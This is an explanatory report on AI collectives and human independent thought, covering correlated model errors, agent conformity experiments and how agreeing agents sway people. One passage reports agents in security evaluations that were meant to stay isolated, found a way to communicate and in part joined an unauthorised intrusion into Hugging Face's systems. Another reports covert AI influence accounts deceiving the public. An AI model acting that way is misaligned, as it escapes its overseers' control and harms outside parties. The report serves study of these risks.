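# How groups of interacting AI systems affect independent human thought

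## What AI collectives are and what independent thought means

An AI collective is a group of AI systems whose outputs affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. People now take advice from such groups, work alongside them and read what they publish, often without knowing how many systems produced the text. Researchers in AI safety, psychology and social epistemology (the study of how people come to know things through one another) ask how this contact affects people's own reasoning. They are concerned that individuals may give up their own views when several systems tell them the same thing, and that people across whole societies might come to think alike or leave the thinking to machines.

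Suppose a school board member has to vote on banning phones in class. Researchers disagree about whether such bans raise pupils' marks, so she asks three AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps with little human input. Each agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes her a page. All three conclude that bans help a little.

She can't tell from her screen whether she has heard three independent opinions or one opinion three times. If the agents run on different models and found different studies, their agreement is some evidence that they are right. But three products with different names can run on the same underlying model, and different models can repeat the same mistake because they were trained on much the same text. One agent may also have relied on an article that another AI system wrote.

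Some AI collectives use a single model by design. Duke University's *Using an AI council to improve reasoning, verification and decision making* (2026) recommends asking AI to approach a problem in several roles, such as a subject-matter expert, a skeptic and a citation checker, with a final synthesizer to combine their views. The guide describes this "council" as a structured prompt or workflow and warns that it cannot make a model produce the truth. The roles may well raise objections that a single answer would omit. But if one model plays every role, the skeptic has the same blind spots as the expert.

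### What counts as a collective

AI systems form a collective when one system's work influences another's. Three chatbots are a collective if one of them summarises the answers of the other two, or if each relies on web pages that the others helped to write. They are not a collective if they answer in separate windows and none draws on the others' work. The systems do not need a common goal, and their operators do not need to know that the group exists.

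Here, "agreement" among AI systems means only that they give the same answer. Philosophers dispute whether such systems hold justified beliefs. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) sets that dispute aside and defines an epistemic AI agent as a system that can pursue knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and shape the information that others rely on. Such a system can change what people believe whether or not it has beliefs itself.

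A collective can also behave in ways that nobody would expect from its members. Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that agents individually trained to act in line with human values do not necessarily form a collective that does so. Similarly, an agent that faithfully reports what other agents tell it will still pass on their mistakes.

### Four settings in which people meet AI collectives

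The school board member consulted a panel, in which several agents address one person. Microsoft offers a ready-made panel called Model Council, part of the Researcher agent in its Copilot assistant. It sends the same question to one agent that uses OpenAI's GPT models and another that uses Anthropic's Claude models. Users get both reports in full, with a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each contributes. Microsoft lists the feature as early access and says users can then choose an output "with higher confidence". Whether they should feel more confident depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes, which the summary cannot show. Users do know, however, that they are reading two models, and they can compare the reports themselves.

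AI systems also join human groups as members. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was opening ChatGPT as a shared surface for people and agents (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Coworkers can set up a common space where they, ChatGPT and personal agents called Dots can all use the same information, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*. Business customers can also call ChatGPT into a conversation on Slack or Microsoft Teams. An agent's contribution then reaches the whole team at once, and each member sees how the others respond to it. Marchal and colleagues suggest that an agent might help by playing devil's advocate when a team has settled on a view too quickly. Such shared settings are still new, and agents mostly deal with people one-on-one, according to The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about*.

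People on a panel or in a team usually know that they are dealing with AI, but people who come across covert AI accounts believe that each one is a different fellow citizen. According to The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, groups in Iran, China and Israel released hundreds of agents that opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. The Iranian accounts posed as everyday Americans living in major cities, and nearly 80,000 people followed them. The report relies on unnamed US officials and security researchers. These sources attribute one of the campaigns to the Israeli firm IntelEye. A co-founder of IntelEye said that the campaign was a test of AI safety and that the firm runs no influence campaigns.

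The last setting is an ecosystem of agents that read, cite and summarise one another's output without addressing any particular person. Most people encounter it through AI search. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cite through a detector of AI-written text, which flagged some of the sources cited by each. An error could spread through such a system without any agent being dishonest. In an example from Marchal and colleagues, an agent preparing a report on market sentiment picks up a fictional social media story about a company's coming collapse and reports it as news. Other AI systems then take in the report and spread it further.

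Moltbook, a message board for AI agents that Meta bought in March 2026, is a purer example of an ecosystem, though people can still steer it. According to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), a person first tells the agent to read the instructions for joining, and the board's documentation recommends that the agent return every 30 minutes to read, reply and vote. The owner can keep setting the agent's aims and topics. A thread in which fifty agents agree may therefore reflect the wishes of a few owners, and an outside reader can't easily tell whether it does.

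### Independence and epistemic autonomy

"Independent thought" can mean two things, and AI collectives may affect them differently.

Independence, in the sense that matters for pooling opinions, is the degree to which the errors in a set of judgments are unrelated. Independent judgments can still agree, since two careful people may both reach the truth without either copying the other. Groups need independence to be accurate because unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out when people pool their views, while a shared mistake remains however many people repeat it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) applies this to groups of AI agents, which may share models, training data and systematic errors even when they look separate. Their agreement may therefore be weak evidence, and rapid exchange between them can amplify an early mistake.

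Epistemic autonomy is a person's capacity to form, test and revise beliefs by her own assessment of reasons, including reasons for trusting others. The definition includes trust because nobody has time to master every subject. A patient who trusts her doctor because she has reason to think the doctor is competent does not give up any autonomy. People exercise this capacity largely through deliberation, which means weighing reasons for and against a view before settling on it, alone or in a group. Autonomy matters for self-government because citizens who cannot assess the reasons for a policy can hardly hold anyone accountable for it.

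Autonomy and independent judgment can each exist without the other. Suppose all five members of the school board read the same long review of the research on phone bans. They check its reasoning, look up its critics and argue about it for an evening, and each is persuaded. But the review contains a wrong figure that no lay reader could have caught. The members have kept their autonomy, since each thought for herself, but their judgments on this point are not independent because all five took the same error from the same source.

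Now suppose that each member has her own AI adviser and votes as it recommends without asking why. Different companies built the five advisers from different data, and the advisers' errors are unrelated. The members' votes are therefore independent of one another, and the majority vote may be very accurate, perhaps more accurate than the board's own deliberation would have been. But the members have stopped governing, because none of them could explain the decision to a parent or notice if circumstances changed and the decision should change too.

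The second board shows why an AI's record of accuracy does not settle whether the people relying on it think independently. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that relying on AI is not wrong in itself, but that a community gives up part of its intellectual autonomy when it relies on AI for everything and cannot challenge, examine or replace the systems, even if they rarely err. Philosophers disagree about exactly how much dependence is acceptable, but the distinction between accuracy and autonomy matters in practice because the remedies differ. Five advisers with different blind spots would improve the accuracy of a board that follows them without question, but would not help its members understand what they are voting for.

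### Homogenisation and crowding out

People also confuse homogenisation with crowding out. Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of views, ideas or ways of reasoning across a population. Crowding out occurs when AI output displaces human reasoning or participation, which can happen even when the remaining human views are still varied.

The board invites comments from parents before it votes, and a thousand write in. Most first asked an AI assistant what the main arguments were, and the letters make the same few points in much the same order. This is homogenisation, but nobody has been crowded out, because the parents all took part and the board read their letters. Marchal and colleagues fear a similar effect on a larger scale. They argue that if most people rely on agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives, society may come to favour certain ways of framing problems and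 weighing evidence over others.

In another district, a thousand parents write letters without any help, and their views differ widely. The board also receives fifty thousand AI-written comments. It cannot read everything, so it works from a sample that includes few of the parents' letters. The views the board reads may be as varied as before, since AI systems can produce comments on every side of a question, but the parents have less influence on the decision. The same would be true if the parents had expected so many AI-written comments and not bothered to write.

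Counting distinct arguments would therefore reveal the problem in the first district but not in the second. A greater variety of AI models might help the first district, while the second needs some way to make sure people can still take part.

### How the effects could build on one another

These effects matter more if they reinforce one another, as they might in the phone ban example. The three agents agree on a false claim, and board members in many districts consult similar agents and accept it. The boards' minutes and reports go online, where the next generation of agents finds them and treats them as further support. As the agents keep agreeing, boards stop commissioning their own reviews. When the bans turn out not to work as expected some years later, few people still have the skill or habit of questioning the original claim.

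The links in this chain do not have equal support.

| Link | What happens | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems agree | Separate AI systems give the same answers, including the same wrong ones | Experiments that put identical questions to many models and compare their errors |
| Agreement reaches people | People take the agreement as evidence, or go along with it | Experiments with one person facing several agents, and with groups that have AI members |
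| People's output returns to the systems | People publish work that AI has shaped, and later systems learn from it or cite it | Experiments on separate parts of the loop; argument for the loop as a whole |
| People reason less for themselves | People hand over tasks and lose practice, or withdraw | Mostly short experiments on individuals; argument for lasting effects and for institutions |
| Society corrects its errors less well | Fewer people can notice a mistake that everyone shares | Argument |

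The results of an experiment on one link may also not hold outside the laboratory. Covert accounts are the clearest example. AI lets their operators produce more and better material, but DiResta (2026) points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it remains an open question whether such campaigns influence public opinion.

The last link concerns whole societies over many years, which no laboratory can reproduce. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that people who rely on an AI system to understand a field for them do not master it themselves, which makes them less able to oversee systems that make mistakes. It also argues that once a community accepts lower standards for justifying a belief, each member has less reason to keep to higher ones. The argument is plausible, but it depends on people not building new checks as the old ones weaken.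 A school board that had missed a mistake once might well start paying for its own reviews again.

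## Why AI systems agree with one another, and what their agreement is worth

The school board member cannot tell from her screen why her three agents agree. They may agree because of the research on phone bans, because the models share a mistake, or because one agent influenced another. Researchers have mostly studied shared mistakes and mutual influence separately, and both affect how much the agents' agreement should change her mind.

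### Mistakes that models share

Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on most questions because most of their answers are correct, so their rate of agreement is a poor measure of how alike they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looks only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measures how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

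The data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice tests. Stanford's Helm leaderboard covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most with ten options. There the models' wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance.

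Models from the same company or with the same base architecture made the same mistakes more often, as one would expect if a common origin were the cause. But more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when they came from rival companies and after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A customer who used both to get a second opinion would have gained very little from the second model.

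Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a measure that also takes account of how confident the models are:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it gives to the options. Expected agreement is the same chance for two unrelated models that are as accurate as the first two and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A score of zero means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each model with others in its band from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

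Nobody has fully explained why. Overlapping training data is an obvious possible cause, and in a preliminary analysis Goel and colleagues found the trend stronger among models with extra training in following instructions. The tests may also contribute. Both studies assume that unrelated models would spread their mistakes evenly across the wrong options, but test writers choose wrong options to be tempting, so even unrelated models would often pick the same one. And where the answer key is wrong, models that give the right answer will appear to share a mistake. The figures may therefore overstate how much of the similarity comes from a common origin. But if every model on a panel picks the same tempting wrong option, the person relying on the panel still gets a wrong answer.

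Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared judgments could affect job applicants. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the gap is error. But applicants whom one model ranks too low can't count on the next firm's model to rank them higher.

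### Agreement where there is no right answer

The evidence on open-ended questions is more disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models 50 times to write a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. They concluded that models are converging on the same ideas and that this threatens human creativity in the long term.

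Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, put nearly the same request to 15 newer models and recorded what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent, and the rest included pickpockets, glaciers and candles. In a set of answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, a river appeared in 90 percent. They reject the claim that the answers form two clusters, but confirm that most answers use the same image.

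Their more serious objection is about measurement. Jiang and colleagues scored how similar two texts were and counted a score above 0.8 as convergence. For comparison they used answers to unrelated requests, which naturally score close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity may therefore come from answering the same question in a similar style. That doesn't explain all of it, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

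The original study also collected no human answers, and people might well have produced many rivers too. However, Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

### How agents fall in with a majority

Agents that start out divided can also end up agreeing. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* by giving agents a meaningless choice. The study made news in August 2026, when *Science Advances* published a version.

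Half the agents in each group began with one option and half with the other. The options were labelled k and z, and the program kept swapping the labels at random so that a model's preference for one letter would cancel out. The program picked an agent at random, gave it a list of the other agents and their current choices, and asked it to choose an option. The agent had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree with anyone. The program recorded the answer and repeated this until the agents had answered about ten times each on average.

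With 50 agents, groups running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in every run. Groups running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. One equation described the behaviour of almost all the models:

P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

P is the probability that an agent picks the first option. The lead, m, is the share of agents supporting that option minus the share supporting the other. The function tanh outputs a number between −1 and 1, which keeps P between 0 and 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force, and it measures how strongly a lead influences the next agent's choice.

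Suppose a group is split 60 to 40, so m is 0.2. If β is 0, the next agent is equally likely to join either side. If β is 1, it joins the majority about 60 percent of the time, which maintains the existing split. If β is 3, it joins the majority 77 percent of the time, so the lead tends to grow and the next agent faces a stronger pull. A majority can therefore reinforce itself only when β is above 1.

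More capable models generally had a higher β, but for most models β fell as the group grew. Larger groups also need a higher β to reach complete agreement, because they have more agents that might disagree. Each model therefore has a group size beyond which unanimity is very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. When they started with one group of 150 Llama agents and divided it whenever it failed to agree, they ended up with smaller groups that did agree. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

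The headline figure should be treated with some caution because De Marzo and colleagues timed only one run of GPT-4 Turbo with 1,000 agents, and all the models date from 2023 and 2024. Following the majority is also a reasonable way to choose between two meaningless letters. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the agents had no correct answer to find and nothing at stake. The experiment shows that a thousand agents can agree without evidence, but it didn't test whether they would ignore evidence if they had some.

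### Conventions that nobody chose

Agents can reach a common choice without seeing the whole group. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play a naming game in randomly chosen pairs. The two agents simultaneously picked a name from a list of ten letters, and each gained 100 points if they matched or lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention a larger population. Populations of 24 agents settled on a single name, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

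Even when single agents showed no preference between two names, a population of agents usually settled on a particular one. The bias came from how the models responded to their own histories. In a test with the names Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent that had failed first with M and then with Q chose M 85 percent of the time. With the order of failures reversed, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q equally often, but the Llama agent did so only 45 percent of the time. Differences like this add up over many rounds, and asking an agent for its first choice would not reveal them.

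Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions. They added agents that always used the other name and increased their number until the rest switched. The share needed ranged from 2 percent in a Llama 3 population to 67 percent in a Llama 2 population, depending partly on which name the population had started with. Similar experiments with people point to a threshold of about 25 percent.

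*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to groups of very different sizes, mostly by simulating agents from choice probabilities extracted from four models. Interaction sometimes strengthened single agents' preferences, sometimes created a preference where there had been none, and sometimes reversed one. Given the words "her" and "his", for example, single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, but populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of the other two on "his".

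Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, every population that reached agreement chose the same word each time. De Marzo and colleagues studied whether large groups agree at all, while Flint and colleagues mainly studied what they agree on, so their findings are compatible. Running a large group again is a poor check on its answer, because the group may repeat that answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is right.

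### When agents have something to go on

Most questions that people put to AI systems are less arbitrary than a choice between two letters. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the majority experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as social justice and the environment. They added a second term, h, to the equation for the model's own leaning:

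P = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

If the members' leaning toward one view is strong relative to the pull of the majority, the group ends up at that view from any starting point. If the leaning is weak, the group can get stuck on the opposite view.

With Gemma 3 27B, the starting split affected the outcome on one question but not on another. Groups of 50 agents that started evenly divided came to favour gender self-identification over classification by biological sex, but when 90 percent of the agents started out favouring biological sex, virtually every group stayed with that view. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always ended up favouring renewable energy. The equation predicts that groups could get stuck on about 60 percent of the opinion pairs for Gemini and about 30 percent for ChatGPT.

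A temporary push could have the same effect as a lopsided start. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their view to a group of 50, and later removed them. On the gender question, the group kept the added agents' view. On the energy question, it returned to its original view, even when 225 agents had been added. De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck groups "misaligned", meaning only that they hold a view their members lean against. The researchers did not test whether that view is false or harmful.

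Models do better when the majority is plainly wrong. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) placed a model among seven peers and varied how many opposed the wrong answer. When none did, large models adopted the wrong answer 7.1 percent of the time and small models 27.8 percent. Large models gave way less with each dissenting peer added, but small models hardly improved until the dissenters were close to a majority. So capable models seem to follow a majority more readily when the choice is meaningless, and less readily when they can tell the majority is wrong. The studies used different models and set-ups, however, so this comparison is loose.

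Many decisions lie in between, because they call for judgment and have no answer that a model could look up. In *Who Has the Final Say?*, Arlinghaus, Kenneweg and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o which of two applicants was better suited to a job as a long-haul pilot. They then told it that others preferred the other applicant and asked for its final choice. When eight people all disagreed with it, GPT-4o switched in 1,134 of 1,135 runs. When one person disagreed, it switched in 40 percent. Against the group of eight, it even gave up the one applicant of four whom it almost always chose when deciding alone. This is a single model from 2024, and newer ones may switch less often. But a hiring decision resembles the phone ban question more than a test with an answer key does.

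### Agents outside the laboratory

These experiments make agreement easy because all the agents in a group usually run on the same model, and they either see everyone's choice or earn points for matching. Agents outside experiments may have different instructions and see only part of what the others do.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* describes something closer to a natural test, which occurred during security evaluations at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Agents can therefore form common aims without anyone arranging it. However, about 500 did not join, and one cannot tell from the numbers alone whether they held back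 or were busy with something else.

De Marzo and colleagues report that agents on Moltbook, a message board for agents, form complex structures like those of human social networks. But agents could form such networks without coming to share any opinions. Opinions on Moltbook would probably converge less than in the laboratory, because each agent reads posts instead of a complete tally of opinions, and its owner may be steering it. Voting could increase convergence by drawing attention to posts that are already popular.

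Even if Moltbook's agents all agreed, an observer could not tell from their posts whether they had influenced one another. Agents that run on the same model might have written the same thing without reading each other's posts. To separate the effect of influence from that of a shared model, a researcher would have to ask the agents for their views before they read the board and again afterwards.

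### What five agreeing agents are worth

A simple calculation shows how much damage shared errors do. Suppose the board member asks five agents a yes-or-no question, and each has a 70% chance of being right. Before asking, she thinks yes and no are equally likely.

Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, at least three of the five will be right about 84 percent of the time. A unanimous answer is more reliable. All five are right with probability 0.7⁵, or 0.168, and all five are wrong with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.0024, so when they all agree, the odds are about 69 to 1 that they are right.

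Now suppose that with probability 0.6 all five agents give the same answer, as if one had answered and the rest had copied it, and that otherwise they answer independently. Each agent is still right 70 percent of the time, but the correlation between any two of them is now 0.6. The majority is right with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.837, or about 75 percent.

Unanimity loses nearly all its value as evidence. The five agree on the right answer with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.168, or 0.487. They agree on the wrong one with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.0024, or 0.181. The odds that a unanimous answer is right are now only about 2.7 to 1.

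| Whom she asks | How often the majority is right | Odds in favour of a unanimous answer |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 70% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Five independent agents | 84% | 69 to 1 |
| Five agents that copy one draw 60% of the time | 75% | 2.7 to 1 |

The difference matters most if she starts out doubtful. If she thought the odds were 3 to 1 against phone bans, a unanimous yes from five independent agents would move her to 23 to 1 in favour, but the same yes from the correlated agents would leave her slightly below even odds.

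More agents would not solve the problem. The jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, holds that the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right, provided that the members judge independently and each is right more often than wrong. If 15 independent agents were each right 70 percent of the time, their majority would be right 95 percent of the time. But the theorem does not apply to the 60 percent of cases in which everyone copies the same draw, because the group is then right only as often as one agent. Even with an unlimited number of agents, the majority would be right with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1, or 82 percent.

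Unanimity in a very large group is even weaker evidence than unanimity among five. A hundred independent agents would almost never all agree, so if a hundred agents do agree, they have almost certainly copied, and the odds in favour of their answer fall back to 2.3 to 1, the same as for one agent. A little dissent can strengthen the evidence. If four of the five say yes and one says no, they can't all have copied the same draw, and the odds in favour of yes rise to nearly 13 to 1.

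That last result depends on the assumption that agents copy either completely or not at all. Three agents might share a mistake while two others do not, and a single dissenter would then prove much less. The figure of 0.6 is also only an illustration. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, but that is a different measure. On a question with only two possible answers, two wrong models always match. The board member would need to know how often her agents are wrong on the same questions, which will vary by subject.

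### What restores independence, and where it fails

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* proposes several safeguards for research by AI agents. Those who run the review process would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and would record each reviewer's judgment before the reviewers see one another's. The proposals are aimed at scientific journals, but a school board could apply most of them to a panel of advisers.

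Using different model families reduces the mistakes that come from a common origin, which may be worth some loss of individual accuracy. Five independent agents that are each right only 65 percent of the time would produce a correct majority slightly more often than the five correlated agents in the example, and when they all agreed, the odds that they were right would be 22 to 1. Independent models are hard to find, however, because the most accurate ones tend to share mistakes even when they come from different companies. A buyer who picks the five highest scorers may well pick five with the same weaknesses.

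Recording each agent's answer before the agents communicate prevents them from following one another. Arlinghaus and colleagues likewise advise people to ask an AI system for its assessment before telling it what others think. But recording answers first does not remove mistakes the agents learned in training, and agents that never communicate can still rely on the same faulty web page.

Flint and colleagues cite experiments in which pairs of agents gave more accurate answers after debating, so keeping agents apart permanently would have a drawback too. A panel can provide both independent answers and the benefit of debate if the agents answer alone first and then discuss. The board member should use the first answers to judge how far the agents agree. If they reach a consensus in discussion, she should treat it as one answer, possibly a better one, and not as five separate votes.

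Choosing different operators guards against another common influence, because whoever runs an agent writes its instructions, decides which sources it can search, and may have a stake in the answer. A company that sells lockable phone pouches, for example, should not supply all five advisers on phone bans. Rival operators may still use the same model, so *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* also calls for records of which model produced each judgment. Such records would show if all five advisers were copies of one model, but they would not have explained why the Google and Writer models made nearly identical mistakes.

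An AI system that checks the panel's work can share the panel's errors. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether answers from 39 models were correct. After allowing for accuracy, they still found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model at 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model at 67 percent, although the Llama model had done better on a test with known answers. Choosing a judge from another company may not help, because the judges also favored similar models outside their own families.

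Kim and colleagues recommend checking AI judges against questions whose answers are known, and the same test would work for a panel. The board member could ask her agents older questions about education policy that trials have since settled, and count how often they were wrong together. But she would need trials whose results the agents could not have learned in training or found online, and there may be few of those. Even agents that did well on class sizes or homework might not do well on phones.

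## How a group of agreeing AI agents moves one person's opinion

Suppose the school board member doubts that phone bans help, and her three advisers, which she knows are machines, all tell her that they do. She might change her mind because their agreement looks like evidence, or because she is uncomfortable being the only one who disagrees. Psychologists have studied both reactions in human groups since the 1950s, and recent experiments have looked for them in people who talk to several AI agents at once.

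### From Asch to robots

The psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of his assistants had all given the same wrong answer. Although the right answer was easy to see, participants followed the group in about a third of the trials in which it was wrong, and about three-quarters did so at least once, according to Lee and Lee (2026) in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*. The pressure to conform was strongest with a majority of three, and a single ally weakened it.

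Groups of robots have had less consistent effects. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) describes three experiments. Brandstetter and colleagues repeated Asch's study with robots that simply stated their opinions and found no significant conformity. Salomons and colleagues did find conformity, using a different version of the task. Vollmer and colleagues found that children went along with a group of robots while adults tended to resist. Lee and Lee add that people conform more when they trust the robots, and that they seem to need at least three robots before they see a group.

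There are two competing explanations for why a group of agreeing agents moves a person's opinion. In informational influence, people change their view because they take the agreement as evidence. In normative influence, they go along with the group to fit in or avoid disapproval. If the influence is informational, agreement should matter more on questions of fact than on questions of taste, and it should matter less once a person learns that the agents are copies of one model. If it is normative, people should feel left out when they disagree, and learning that the agents are copies may not weaken the effect much.

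It was not obvious that AI agents would exert either kind of influence, because five agents may be copies of one model, and most people have less reason to want a chatbot's approval than a colleague's.

### One, three or five agents

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether the number of agents matters. People talked with one, three or five agents about whether public roads should be open to self-driving cars and whether violent video games make young people violent. Participants knew the agents were AI. The agents took the participant's side on one question and the opposite side on the other.

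The arguments came from a fixed script, so everyone on the same side of a question read the same ones. Depending on the group, one agent presented all the arguments or three or five agents took turns. GPT-4 supplied only brief replies, such as a follow-up question. The analysis covers 93 or 94 people (the paper gives both figures), about 30 in each group.

Participants rated their opinions on a scale from 1 to 6 before and after the conversations. When the agents disagreed with them, participants facing three agents moved 0.51 points toward the agents' view on average, while those facing one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. That gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for less than half an hour of conversation. But the difference between the groups was significant on only one of the two topics, and there was almost none on the other.

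People facing five opposing agents did not change their opinions significantly more than people facing one. Song and colleagues suggest that five agents provoked reactance, in which people harden their views because they feel pressured. But they did not measure reactance, and they report no significant difference between the groups facing three and five opposing agents. Participants' own accounts are also evidence against this explanation, since 37 percent of those who faced five opposing agents reported some change of opinion, compared with 29 percent of those who faced three and 18 percent of those who faced one. An older experiment gives the reactance explanation some support. According to Sasaki and Inaba, Fujiwara and colleagues found in 2009 that extra one-sided persuaders made people feel more alienated and persuaded fewer of them.

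When the agents agreed with participants, those with five agents ended up with more extreme views than those with three. Neither group differed significantly from participants with one agent, so the number of agents alone probably doesn't explain the result.

The clearest finding was that people with five agents reported more pressure to agree than people with one. On a seven-point scale, their ratings of pressure averaged 3.8 on one topic and 3.7 on the other, compared with 3.1 and 2.9 for people with one agent. One participant compared the agents to a high school clique. Ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly between the groups. Song and colleagues conclude that a group of agents exerts normative but not informational influence, perhaps because people assume that all the agents run on the same system and are repeating themselves. That assumption would have been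 correct in this experiment, since one script supplied all the arguments.

Two features of the study weaken that conclusion. The questionnaire on informational influence included the statement "My decision was influenced by the opinion of the agent(s)", which someone who gave in to pressure could also agree with. The larger groups also differed from the single agent in more than size. The agents praised one another's points, and a host agent remarked that they all agreed, which made one participant feel like an outsider "for a split second". A panel that only lists three reports might put much less pressure on people.

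### Unanimous, divided and shifting groups

Lee and Lee kept the number of agents at three and varied how many opposed the participant. The 127 participants, from the United Kingdom and the United States, each discussed one factual claim, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and one question of value, such as whether customers must always tip in restaurants. They rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, before the chat and after each of four rounds. The agents all ran on GPT-4o, with instructions to support or oppose the participant's first answer.

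| Condition | Agents opposing the participant | Switched sides at least once, factual claim | Switched sides at least once, value question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Three throughout | 46% | 12% |
| Single dissenter | One throughout | 26% | 9% |
| Gradual switch | One at first, two in round three, three in round four | 37% | 9% |

Opinions on factual claims moved furthest and fastest when all the agents opposed the person. Lee and Lee compared this condition with the gradual-switch condition using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. It was 0.68 after the first round and between 0.97 and 1.06 after the later rounds, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. Opinions on value questions moved much less, and by about the same amount in all three conditions.

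These figures count movement in either direction, though, so they don't show whether the agents won people over. A person who went from +20 to +40 after hearing three objections counts the same as one who went from +20 to 0. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, they found no reliable difference between the conditions, and they found no significant difference in how many people switched sides. Of the people who faced unanimous opposition on a factual claim, 24 percent stayed below their starting position throughout, 17 percent stayed above it, and the rest went back and forth.

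The size of the early gap is also somewhat uncertain. The gradual-switch and single-dissenter groups faced the same line-up for the first two rounds, yet the unanimous group moved significantly further than the gradual-switch group and not significantly further than the single-dissenter group. With about 40 people in each condition, chance probably explains part of this difference.

Confidence followed a different pattern. On factual claims, people in the gradual-switch condition gained more confidence than people who had faced one dissenter throughout (g = 0.77). In a shorter paper on the same experiment, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when the information has not changed. One participant felt that they must have missed something when other agents began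 to join the dissenter, while other participants found the sudden reversals confusing or suspicious. The agents switched because the program replaced their instructions on schedule, so the switch itself was no evidence of whether the claim was true. However, unlike in Song and colleagues' study, the agents' messages were not scripted, so an agent that changed sides may have brought new arguments, which could account for some of the added confidence.

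These results fit informational influence better than Song and colleagues' results do. Agreement mattered mainly on questions with a right answer, and people who faced unanimous opposition did not report yielding to social pressure significantly more than the others did. But people may not notice that they have yielded, or may not want to admit it. Also, one experiment varied the number of agents while the other varied how much they agreed, and a person can feel both kinds of influence at once.

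### Watching another AI change its mind

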